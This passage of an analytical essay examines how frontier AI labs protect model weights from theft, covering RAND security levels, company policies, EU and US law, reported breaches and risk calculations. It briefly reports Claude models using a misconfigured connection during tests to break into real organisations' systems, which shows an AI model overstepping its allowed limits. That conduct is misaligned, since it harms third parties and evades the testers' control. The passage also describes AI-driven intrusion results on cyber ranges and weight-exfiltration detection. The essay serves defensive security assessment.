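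The SL4 recommendation also depends on politics. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers could stop treating the regime's members as threats to one another's weights. That is optimistic about espionage, since governments have often spied on countries they had agreements with.

### Who checks Anthropic's claims

Anthropic reports on its safeguards every three to six months. Under the February policy, its own experts draft each risk report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could transform AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main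 procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to ask for an outside review. The trust must also approve the reviewers.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The section concerns the risk that a model misbehaves inside an organisation that relies on it, and weight security is only one of the barriers it covers. The reviewers worked solely from the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a document can find weak arguments in it, but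 they can't discover unreported security failures, such as a copy of the weights left on a forgotten server. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

The public sees less than the reviewers do. In the February report, the appendix on weight security takes up about two of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the appendix before it entirely. Companies have good reason to keep such details private, because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the company's conclusions, and at least one in that report was too favourable.

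The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a correction to Anthropic's February report. Contractors employed through outside vendors to give feedback on Anthropic's models had conversations with them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it had published.

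The change is small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the mistake came from an incomplete list of places to check, so checking the listed systems more carefully would not have found it. A company can make the same mistake about copies of its weights.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends controls broadly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

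SL2 covers professional, opportunistic attackers, so it is less lax than it may seem for a model that helps people build weapons. Anthropic recommends much the same level for known chemical and biological weapons. Both companies recommend about SL4 once a model can automate AI research. The levels probably differ partly because states have the most to gain from automated research, while the main worry about known weapons is that smaller groups could acquire them.

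Google DeepMind's framework lists security targets, but not the level that Google's systems have reached. Google DeepMind shares Anthropic's view that one company's security is less useful if others don't match it. Google has defended its networks against state hackers for many years, so its weights may be better protected than those of younger companies, but this is a guess based on its history.

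The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and does not use RAND's security levels. A High model needs safeguards against misuse and adequate security controls. OpenAI's examples of these controls include hardware-backed logins, monitoring of outgoing data and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet specified the controls that a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified them. A group of employees advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

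OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust, and possibly lower, its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

OpenAI's promise is harder to test because it doesn't name an attacker. If a criminal syndicate stole weights from a system that a company had declared to be at SL3, the theft would be evidence against the declaration, but a company that had promised only "sufficient" security could reply that it had never meant to stop that group.

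A company's overall safety score can't replace a security level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so they don't need protection from theft after release, and its grade reflects other concerns.

### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of these laws. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

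Under the code, a company sets a security goal that names the attackers it aims to stop. These attackers must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company should expect given how capable its models are. The code does not require a RAND level. It also doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider the company has to plan for, which is where ASL-3 and SL3 differ.

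The company has to protect the weights, including those of old models and backups, until it publishes or securely deletes them. It may skip these security measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and signatories must send it their safety frameworks and model reports. Signatories publish summaries of these only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks. If somebody steals the weights, the company has five days after learning of it to send the AI Office a first report, but the public may hear much later or not at all.

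California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and the state can fine them if they don't follow what they published. But the law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside security audit. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it for years without the developer having to report the theft. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

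| Policy or law | Attackers it names | What it leaves out | Who checks | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Criminals, corporate spies, insiders without access to the systems that process weights | States with new zero-day attacks, sophisticated insiders | Company staff, with some outside review | Policy and redacted risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Attackers above the recommended level | Mainly company staff | Framework and model reports |
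| OpenAI | No fixed list | No explicit exclusions | Company staff, with possible audits | Framework and model reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects | Models weaker than a downloadable one | The AI Office | Summaries where needed |
| California's SB 53 | Insiders and outsiders, without grades of skill | Released models | The state attorney general enforces the law | The company's framework |

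### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national-security official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

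Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions.

Even retellings of the story differ on the rating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts the two companies at or just below security level 3 (SL3), while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below it. The difference may come from loose paraphrasing, but it matters to a regulator that requires at least SL3.

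Anthropic's objection is serious because outsiders can't see much of what separates SL3 from SL2. RAND may have learned about some of it through interviews or documents, but it would have had to take other people's word for it. The Pentagon's confidence scale assigns at most Medium confidence to a rating based only on documents.

RAND's lack of access could have made the rating too low, if it assumed that any control it couldn't see was missing, or too high, if it accepted what Anthropic had published. The overstated ratings at Australian agencies make a rating that is too high a real possibility. Anthropic could settle much of the question by letting an outside team inspect its systems and publish the resulting level, with the sensitive details removed.

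RAND's levels apply to individual systems, so a single rating for a whole company is also hard to interpret. A laboratory may keep an unreleased model on a tightly controlled cluster and serve an older one from rented data centres around the world. "At or just below SL3" might describe the strongest system, the weakest or some average. Only the systems that hold the newest model, including backups, matter to a thief who wants it.

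*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, also estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3. This estimate adds less confidence than a second independent inspection would, because people who study this small field read the same documents and talk to the same experts.

The dispute over SL3 matters less when the attacker is a state, because Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about that threat. According to Faisal, the company's August risk report described sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-day attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also said that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

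Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic does not claim SL4 for these models. The claim that no other developer meets the standard is less reliable, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems and looks better if everyone shares the problem. It is not known whether Anthropic and OpenAI meet SL3, or how well they would withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled engineer.

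There is even less evidence about OpenAI. The accounts of the story include no admission from OpenAI like the one in Anthropic's report. Publishing that admission could make Anthropic look less secure than a company that has published less, and penalising it for that would encourage every laboratory to disclose as little as possible.

Security has already affected at least one decision about training. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next frontier model by six weeks for safety and security work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A security level should inform this kind of decision, but the stated condition is the company's own satisfaction, so outsiders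 can't tell how much security would be enough to end the delay.

### Incidents at the laboratories

The known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 involved access to accounts or code, or use of a model. Published reports don't describe anyone copying the weights of a leading model.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used models unrelated to their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web reports that this access lasted several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

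*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same incident. It reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release.

An API key lets its holder use a model but not copy it, so Anthropic could cut the contractors off. It could not have done so if they had taken the weights. The incident therefore doesn't refute a claim of SL3, which concerns theft of the weights. It does raise doubt about detection, because Anthropic reacted quickly only after an outsider told it where to look. If a similar route had led to the weights and gone unnoticed for two weeks, a fast reaction would have come too late. Anthropic probably watches its weights much more closely than its vendors' feedback platforms, but the public can't check how much more.

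OpenAI's incident began when three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Such programmes encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

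Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the team took over two employee accounts in July. The technology site Tom's Hardware, which Harjas cites, reported that the team also got into OpenAI's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof.

Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. That seems a reasonable inference for code and internal documents, because Hacktron's team was much smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 grade, and a state can use far more people and time. But the inference skips several steps when applied to weights. Hacktron got about as far as having an employee's login, which is where RAND's red-team test for SL3 begins.

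Access to a laboratory's code still matters because its software loads the weights and moves them between machines. An attacker who hid a malicious change in that software might not need to break into the weight store. Having a second person review every change can block this route if the reviewer notices the malicious one. Hacktron's harmless change showed that the team could submit code, but not that anyone would have approved a dangerous version.

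Outsiders also can't infer much about how often attacks succeed from one successful bug hunt, since they don't know how many other people tried and failed. OpenAI could fix this flaw because the people who found it reported it. A laboratory without a programme for reporting flaws would get less bad publicity but might be less secure.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave internet access to machines that should have been offline, and Claude models used it to break into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this partly a failure of operational security. The weights were not the target, but SL4 and SL5 rely on isolated networks, so an assessor should test the isolation instead of relying on a network diagram.

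### Why the absence of a known theft is weak evidence

Apart from the leaks of Meta's weights in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024, no theft of a leading lab's weights is publicly known. This is mildly reassuring about some kinds of thieves but is very weak evidence about others.

People noticed those two leaks because copies appeared online. If someone posted a current frontier model, researchers would probably identify it quickly from its answers, and a criminal selling copies would risk exposure with every buyer. No such copy has surfaced, which is some evidence that criminals and activists haven't stolen a frontier model's weights, or at least haven't stolen and then shared them.

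An intelligence service could run a stolen model on its own computers for cyberattacks or research, where nobody outside would see the answers. Even if a model similar to the original appeared in public, it might have been made by distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

Suppose that, before hearing any news, somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a state stole a frontier model during the year. A year with no reported theft would lower that estimate to about 2% if nine in ten such thefts became public within the year, but only to about 18% if one in ten did. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for a careful state.

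The lab may not know about the theft either, since copying a file leaves the original in place. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic found its three test incidents only when it searched old records, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Those break-ins had left complete transcripts in Anthropic's own files, and a thief would try hard to avoid leaving such records.

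Companies that know of an intrusion may decide not to tell the public. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but made no public announcement, reportedly because the hacker had taken no customer data and the company did not consider the incident a threat to national security. The press reported the breach in July 2024. The incident shows that a serious intrusion at a leading laboratory can stay out of the news for more than a year. It doesn't show that OpenAI would hide a theft of weights, because the hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models.

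Outsiders who question labs directly don't always get full answers. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, lists questions about the test incidents that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but a search of test records wouldn't reveal a theft from the servers that hold the weights.

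## Estimating the risk of theft behind a claimed level

An assessor can turn a claim of SL3 into a yearly risk of theft by estimating how likely the claim is to be true, how often attackers will try, and how often they will succeed. The example below does this for an invented laboratory, using illustrative inputs. The laboratory has about a 22% chance of losing its weights to criminals within a year and a 75% chance of losing them to a state.

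### How much two checks raise confidence in the claim

If 1,000 laboratories each said their newest model was on an SL3 system, we might assume that 30% of them were right, meaning the system would meet RAND's definition. The 30% is a guess, but a low starting figure seems reasonable given how many Australian agencies and American contractors couldn't support their own ratings.

All 1,000 laboratories then have a paper audit, in which an outsider reads policies, settings and records but doesn't attack anything. If 90% of the laboratories that meet SL3 pass, and 60% of the others do too, there are 270 correct passes and 420 mistaken ones. Only 39% of the laboratories that passed would then meet SL3.

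Next, a red team attacks the 690 laboratories that passed. If it fails to reach the weights at 80% of those that meet SL3 and 20% of those that don't, then 216 of the 270 that meet SL3 pass this second check, as do 84 of the 420 that don't. Of the 300 laboratories that pass both checks, 72% meet SL3.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 2.57

Odds of 2.57 to 1 equal a probability of 72%. Passing the audit multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because most inadequate laboratories also pass it. Passing the red-team test multiplies them by 4.

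Multiplying in this way assumes that the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose half of the 420 mistaken passes happened because a laboratory left a copy of the weights off its list of systems. If the red team works from the same list, it will never attack that copy, so all 210 of those laboratories will pass the second check too. Then only 46% of the laboratories that pass both checks meet SL3. An assessor should therefore confirm that the list covers every copy of the weights before relying heavily on two passes.

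### From confidence to a yearly risk

Assume that five criminal operations target the laboratory each year. Each succeeds 2% of the time if the system really is at SL3, and 15% of the time if it isn't. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one theft in the year is 9.6% in the first case and 55.6% in the second. The assessor doesn't know which case applies, so each counts in proportion to its probability:

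0.72 × 9.6% + 0.28 × 55.6% ≈ 22%

More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false. For this laboratory, checking whether the system meets SL3, and fixing it if it doesn't, would reduce the risk more than adding controls to a system that already meets SL3.

If two state operations also target the laboratory each year, and each has a 50% chance of success whether or not the claim is true, the chance of at least one theft is 75%. The audit and the red team do not change this figure, because SL3 is not meant to stop intelligence agencies. The SL3 controls would probably help a little in practice, but if they cut each operation's chance of success to 40%, compared with 60% at an inadequate laboratory, the yearly risk would only fall to about 70%.

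These figures leave out theft by insiders, which an SL3 system should also stop. Assuming one insider theft a year for every 10,000 people with access, the 22% would rise to about 23% if 100 people had access, and to about 53% if 5,000 did.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and shows the resulting yearly risk of theft by criminals.

| Input | In the example | Better case | Worse case |
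|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true before any checks | 30% | 60%: risk of 14% | 10%: risk of 37% |
| Inadequate laboratories that pass the audit | 60% | 25%: risk of 16% | 90%: risk of 27% |
| Inadequate laboratories where the red team fails | 20% | 5%: risk of 14% | 60%: risk of 34% |
| Criminal operations per year | 5 | 1: risk of 6% | 20: risk of 51% |
| Success rate if the claim is true | 2% | 0.5%: risk of 17% | 10%: risk of 45% |
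| Success rate if the claim is false | 15% | 5%: risk of 13% | 30%: risk of 30% |

The number of operations matters most over these ranges, and there is very little evidence about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. The criminal wanted access to the model, not necessarily to its weights, but the case shows that a single attacker can add one attempt to the count for each of about 30 companies within a week.

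The closest public figure on state attackers covers critical infrastructure rather than AI laboratories. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the UK's NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. This confirms that states are very active, but an assessor can't use it to work out how many will target one laboratory.

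The success rates have almost no direct support either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, apparently not counting the Meta and Mistral leaks.

That record does allow a rough check. If criminals had attacked five laboratories like the invented one at these rates for three years, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them lost its weights. Either the example overstates the recent risk or some thefts have stayed hidden. For criminals, the first explanation seems more likely, because they can make money more easily by stealing customer data and would probably try to sell any weights they took. The check does little to lower the estimate for states, because a state could keep a theft secret.

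An assessor can find better evidence for the audit and red-team inputs. Research on accounting controls suggests that auditors catch about three-quarters of uncorrected problems. That would put the audit's false-pass rate at 25% instead of 60%, although model security may be harder to audit than accounts. A laboratory can also measure how good its red team is, for example by secretly leaving ten known weaknesses in a test copy of its systems and counting how many the team finds.

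The estimate is better for comparing laboratories than for predicting a theft rate. A laboratory that has passed only the audit has a yearly risk of 38%, compared with 22% for one that has also withstood the red team. With one criminal operation a year, the risks are 10% and 6%, and with 20 they are 72% and 51%. The second laboratory is safer in each case, as long as both attract similar attackers.

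### How AI helps weaker attackers

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues scored attacks for RAND as things stood in 2024, and criminals have gained a great deal of technical help since then. Anthropic examined operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concluded that AI gives other attackers access to capabilities that only states used to have. Three of its cases are especially relevant:

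- One French-speaking activist, working with AI agents and stolen API keys, got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, which included political parties and media outlets.
- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach they took more than a terabyte of data, enough to hold the weights of a large model.
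- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment. It produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only attackers who use its models, so these cases don't show what a typical criminal can do. The attackers also used familiar methods, including phishing, logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. A laboratory that applies basic controls everywhere may therefore lose less protection than an average company.

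The NCSC's assessment is similar. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were releasing record numbers of patches, without a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks. The attackers' tools were also noisy and so easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones may be stealthier.

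Given these findings, whether a system is still at SL3 may depend on how RAND's OC3 grade is defined. If the grade depends on resources such as staff and budget, an OC3 team may now be able to do what once took a much larger team, so the old SL3 controls may no longer be enough for SL3. If it depends on skill, the system can keep its level, but more criminals now count as OC4. Either way, the system has become easier for criminals to break into, so saying it is still at SL3 may be misleading even if true.

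### What current models can do in a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of its 32-step attacks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The network in that test was small and weakly defended.

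AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

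| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

RAND gives an OC2 operation a budget of $10,000, which would pay for 59 attempts at $168 each. A criminal can't simply buy those attempts, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking by ordinary customers. However, models that anyone can download were four to eight months behind the leading ones, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that gap still holds and applies to hacking, criminals could have similar abilities without the safeguards by about mid-2027.

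The range was easier to attack than a well-run laboratory, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main reasons. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also only had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, not get a terabyte of data out past a transfer limit.

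AISI's test therefore mostly measures an early stage of a theft, when an attacker takes over ordinary company systems. CISA's human teams had already done this at well-defended organisations, but AI has made it far cheaper. The controls that separate the weights from those systems now matter more, and the test provides little evidence of how well they would stop an attacker.

### Whether defenders gain as much

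Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told the US Congress that AI can act as a "friendly attacker", write and test patches, and sort through security alerts. An NCSC official said the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. The team behind Linux's core software fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

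Even so, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can let an agent try something reckless and start again if it fails, but a company that lets an agent change its login system may lock out its own staff.

Frontier laboratories are better placed than most defenders because they have their strongest models before anyone else does. They can use them to attack their own systems and repair the flaws before criminals get similar tools. This advantage lasts only a few months, helps only if the repairs keep up with the flaws found, and does little to stop a bribed administrator from stealing the weights.

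The example shows how much depends on which side gains more. The first row repeats the earlier result, and the others are equally invented.

| Scenario | Success rate if claim is true / false | Operations per year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% / 15% | 5 | 22% |
| Criminals become twice as successful | 4% / 30% | 5 | 37% |
| They also attack twice as often | 4% / 30% | 10 | 51% |
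| Defenders halve the success rate | 1% / 7.5% | 5 | 13% |
| Defenders halve it, but attacks double | 1% / 7.5% | 10 | 22% |
| Criminals succeed as often as the example's states | 50% / 50% | 5 | 97% |

If attacks become cheaper, attackers may make more of them, which can cancel out an improvement in defence. In the fifth row, each attack is half as likely to succeed as in the original example, but the laboratory is no safer because there are twice as many attacks.

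If the success rates doubled every year and nothing else changed, a three-year certificate, such as CMMC's, would cover yearly risks of 22%, 37% and 52%. The chance of at least one theft over the three years would be about 65%. Nobody has shown that success rates are doubling. Expert Insights reports an AISI estimate that the length of the cyber operations models can reliably carry out on their own doubles about every five months, which is roughly a fivefold increase in a year. But an attacker who can work five times as long isn't necessarily five times as likely to steal the weights.

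Meserole argues that this progress should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that leading models would score 87% on a software-engineering test a year later. Several scored around 80% and Mythos scored 93%. If progress in hacking is about as predictable, an assessor can set an expiry date for a claimed level instead of waiting for a theft to show that it is out of date.

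### What to ask for besides the level

An assessor who hears "SL3" should ask for five more things. The answers in the table are what the invented laboratory might say.

| Ask for | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| The attackers and the period | "Criminal groups of up to ten professionals, and any employee acting alone, during 2027. We don't claim to stop intelligence services." |
| Attack paths that are still open | "Two administrators can each reach the backup copy without a colleague's approval. We will close this by March." |
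| Test results | "One team with an employee's login reached a dummy copy in June. After repairs, a different team tried for three months and failed." |
| Exceptions | "Hardware keys cover 97% of accounts. The audit left out one research cluster that holds a compressed copy." |
| An expiry date | "30 June 2027, or earlier if we move the weights or a public model can do what our last red team couldn't." |

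The second and fourth answers matter most for deciding whether the claim is true. A laboratory with an unprotected compressed copy probably isn't at SL3, even if the rest of its security is good. An answer of "none" should usually lower an assessor's confidence, because large organisations nearly always have some exceptions, and a laboratory that reports none may not have looked.

The test results should include the tests in which the attackers got in. If a laboratory hires four teams and reports only the one that failed, its account is very misleading. The assessor should ask how many tests were run, what access each team had, and whether anyone retried any successful attack after the flaw was fixed.

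A laboratory should also say how much risk it is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a score of 10% for setting measurable security thresholds. It noted that Anthropic had estimated how many resources it should spend on containment, but called for a threshold for how well the measures had to work. A budget is easier to check than a success rate, but a laboratory can spend a lot and still leave a backup unprotected.

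Publishing all five answers, especially the list of open paths, would help thieves. A regulator or outside assessor could see the full answers, while the public sees only the named attackers, the kind of tests, the overall result and the expiry date. Those details wouldn't be much use to a competent attacker.

### Safety cases and embedded assessors

A safety case puts answers like these into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and aircraft. For model weights, the main claim might be that criminals have less than a 5% chance of copying them during 2027. The laboratory would then have to show that it has listed every copy, that no one can access a copy alone, that the transfer limits work, and that staff would notice an attempt in time.

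Unlike a level, a safety case lets a reader see which step of the argument is weakest. If the laboratory has no evidence that its list of copies is complete, a reader can see that the evidence is missing, whereas a level of "SL3" would look the same with or without it. A safety case can also explain why an unusual defence is as good as the one in RAND's benchmark.

But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. A British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recently completed safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent adviser had taken part in the work, but this did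 not prevent the failure. A laboratory's safety case needs a reviewer whose job is to find what is wrong with it.

Embedded assessors can supply some of that scrutiny. They are outsiders who work inside an organisation for months, with access similar to an employee's. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps resident inspectors at commercial power plants. At a laboratory, an embedded assessor could notice when engineers bypass a rule to meet a deadline, or when someone makes a new copy of the weights after the annual audit.

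Suppose embedded assessors expose half of the 84 inadequate laboratories that had passed both earlier checks. The chance that a remaining claim is true then rises from 72% to 84%, and the yearly risk of theft by criminals falls from 22% to about 17%. The estimated risk of theft by states stays at 75%, because checking an SL3 claim more carefully doesn't raise the system to SL4.

Every embedded assessor is another person whom an intelligence service could recruit, so assessors should have access to records and settings but not to the weights. They may also become friendly with the staff they are meant to check. Embedding assessors does little good if the laboratory can remove them for finding something embarrassing or can decide alone what the public hears. People who understand both AI systems and state espionage are scarce, so smaller laboratories may not find any.

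### The case for keeping the levels

Researchers already use the levels to state what a proposed defence is for. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme for detecting weights hidden in a model's answers. Its stated goal is to help move from SL3 to SL4 by increasing the time a secret theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. A reader who knows the scale can tell which attackers the defence is meant to stop and ask whether the delay is long enough to stop them.

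The levels are useful outside weight security too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) builds on work that includes RAND's five grades of attacker and aims to give developers a common language for describing threat actors. Without one, a company might use "sophisticated attackers" to mean a criminal gang while its regulator takes the phrase to mean a foreign intelligence service.

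Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their extension of the scheme as conditional, not prescriptive. It sets out what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect something against a given attacker. Levels are useful for this because a laboratory can plan and budget for SL4 long before anyone can measure how often an SL4 system fails.

People will always repeat a short label without its conditions. They will cite "SL3" without its expiry date, just as they quote an insurance figure for Cyber Essentials without mentioning who bought the policy. This is the main objection to the levels, but abolishing them wouldn't prevent the problem, because companies would still need a short description of their security. An assessor given a claim of SL3 at least knows which attackers to test it against, whereas words like "strong" or "industry-leading" don't identify any attacker.
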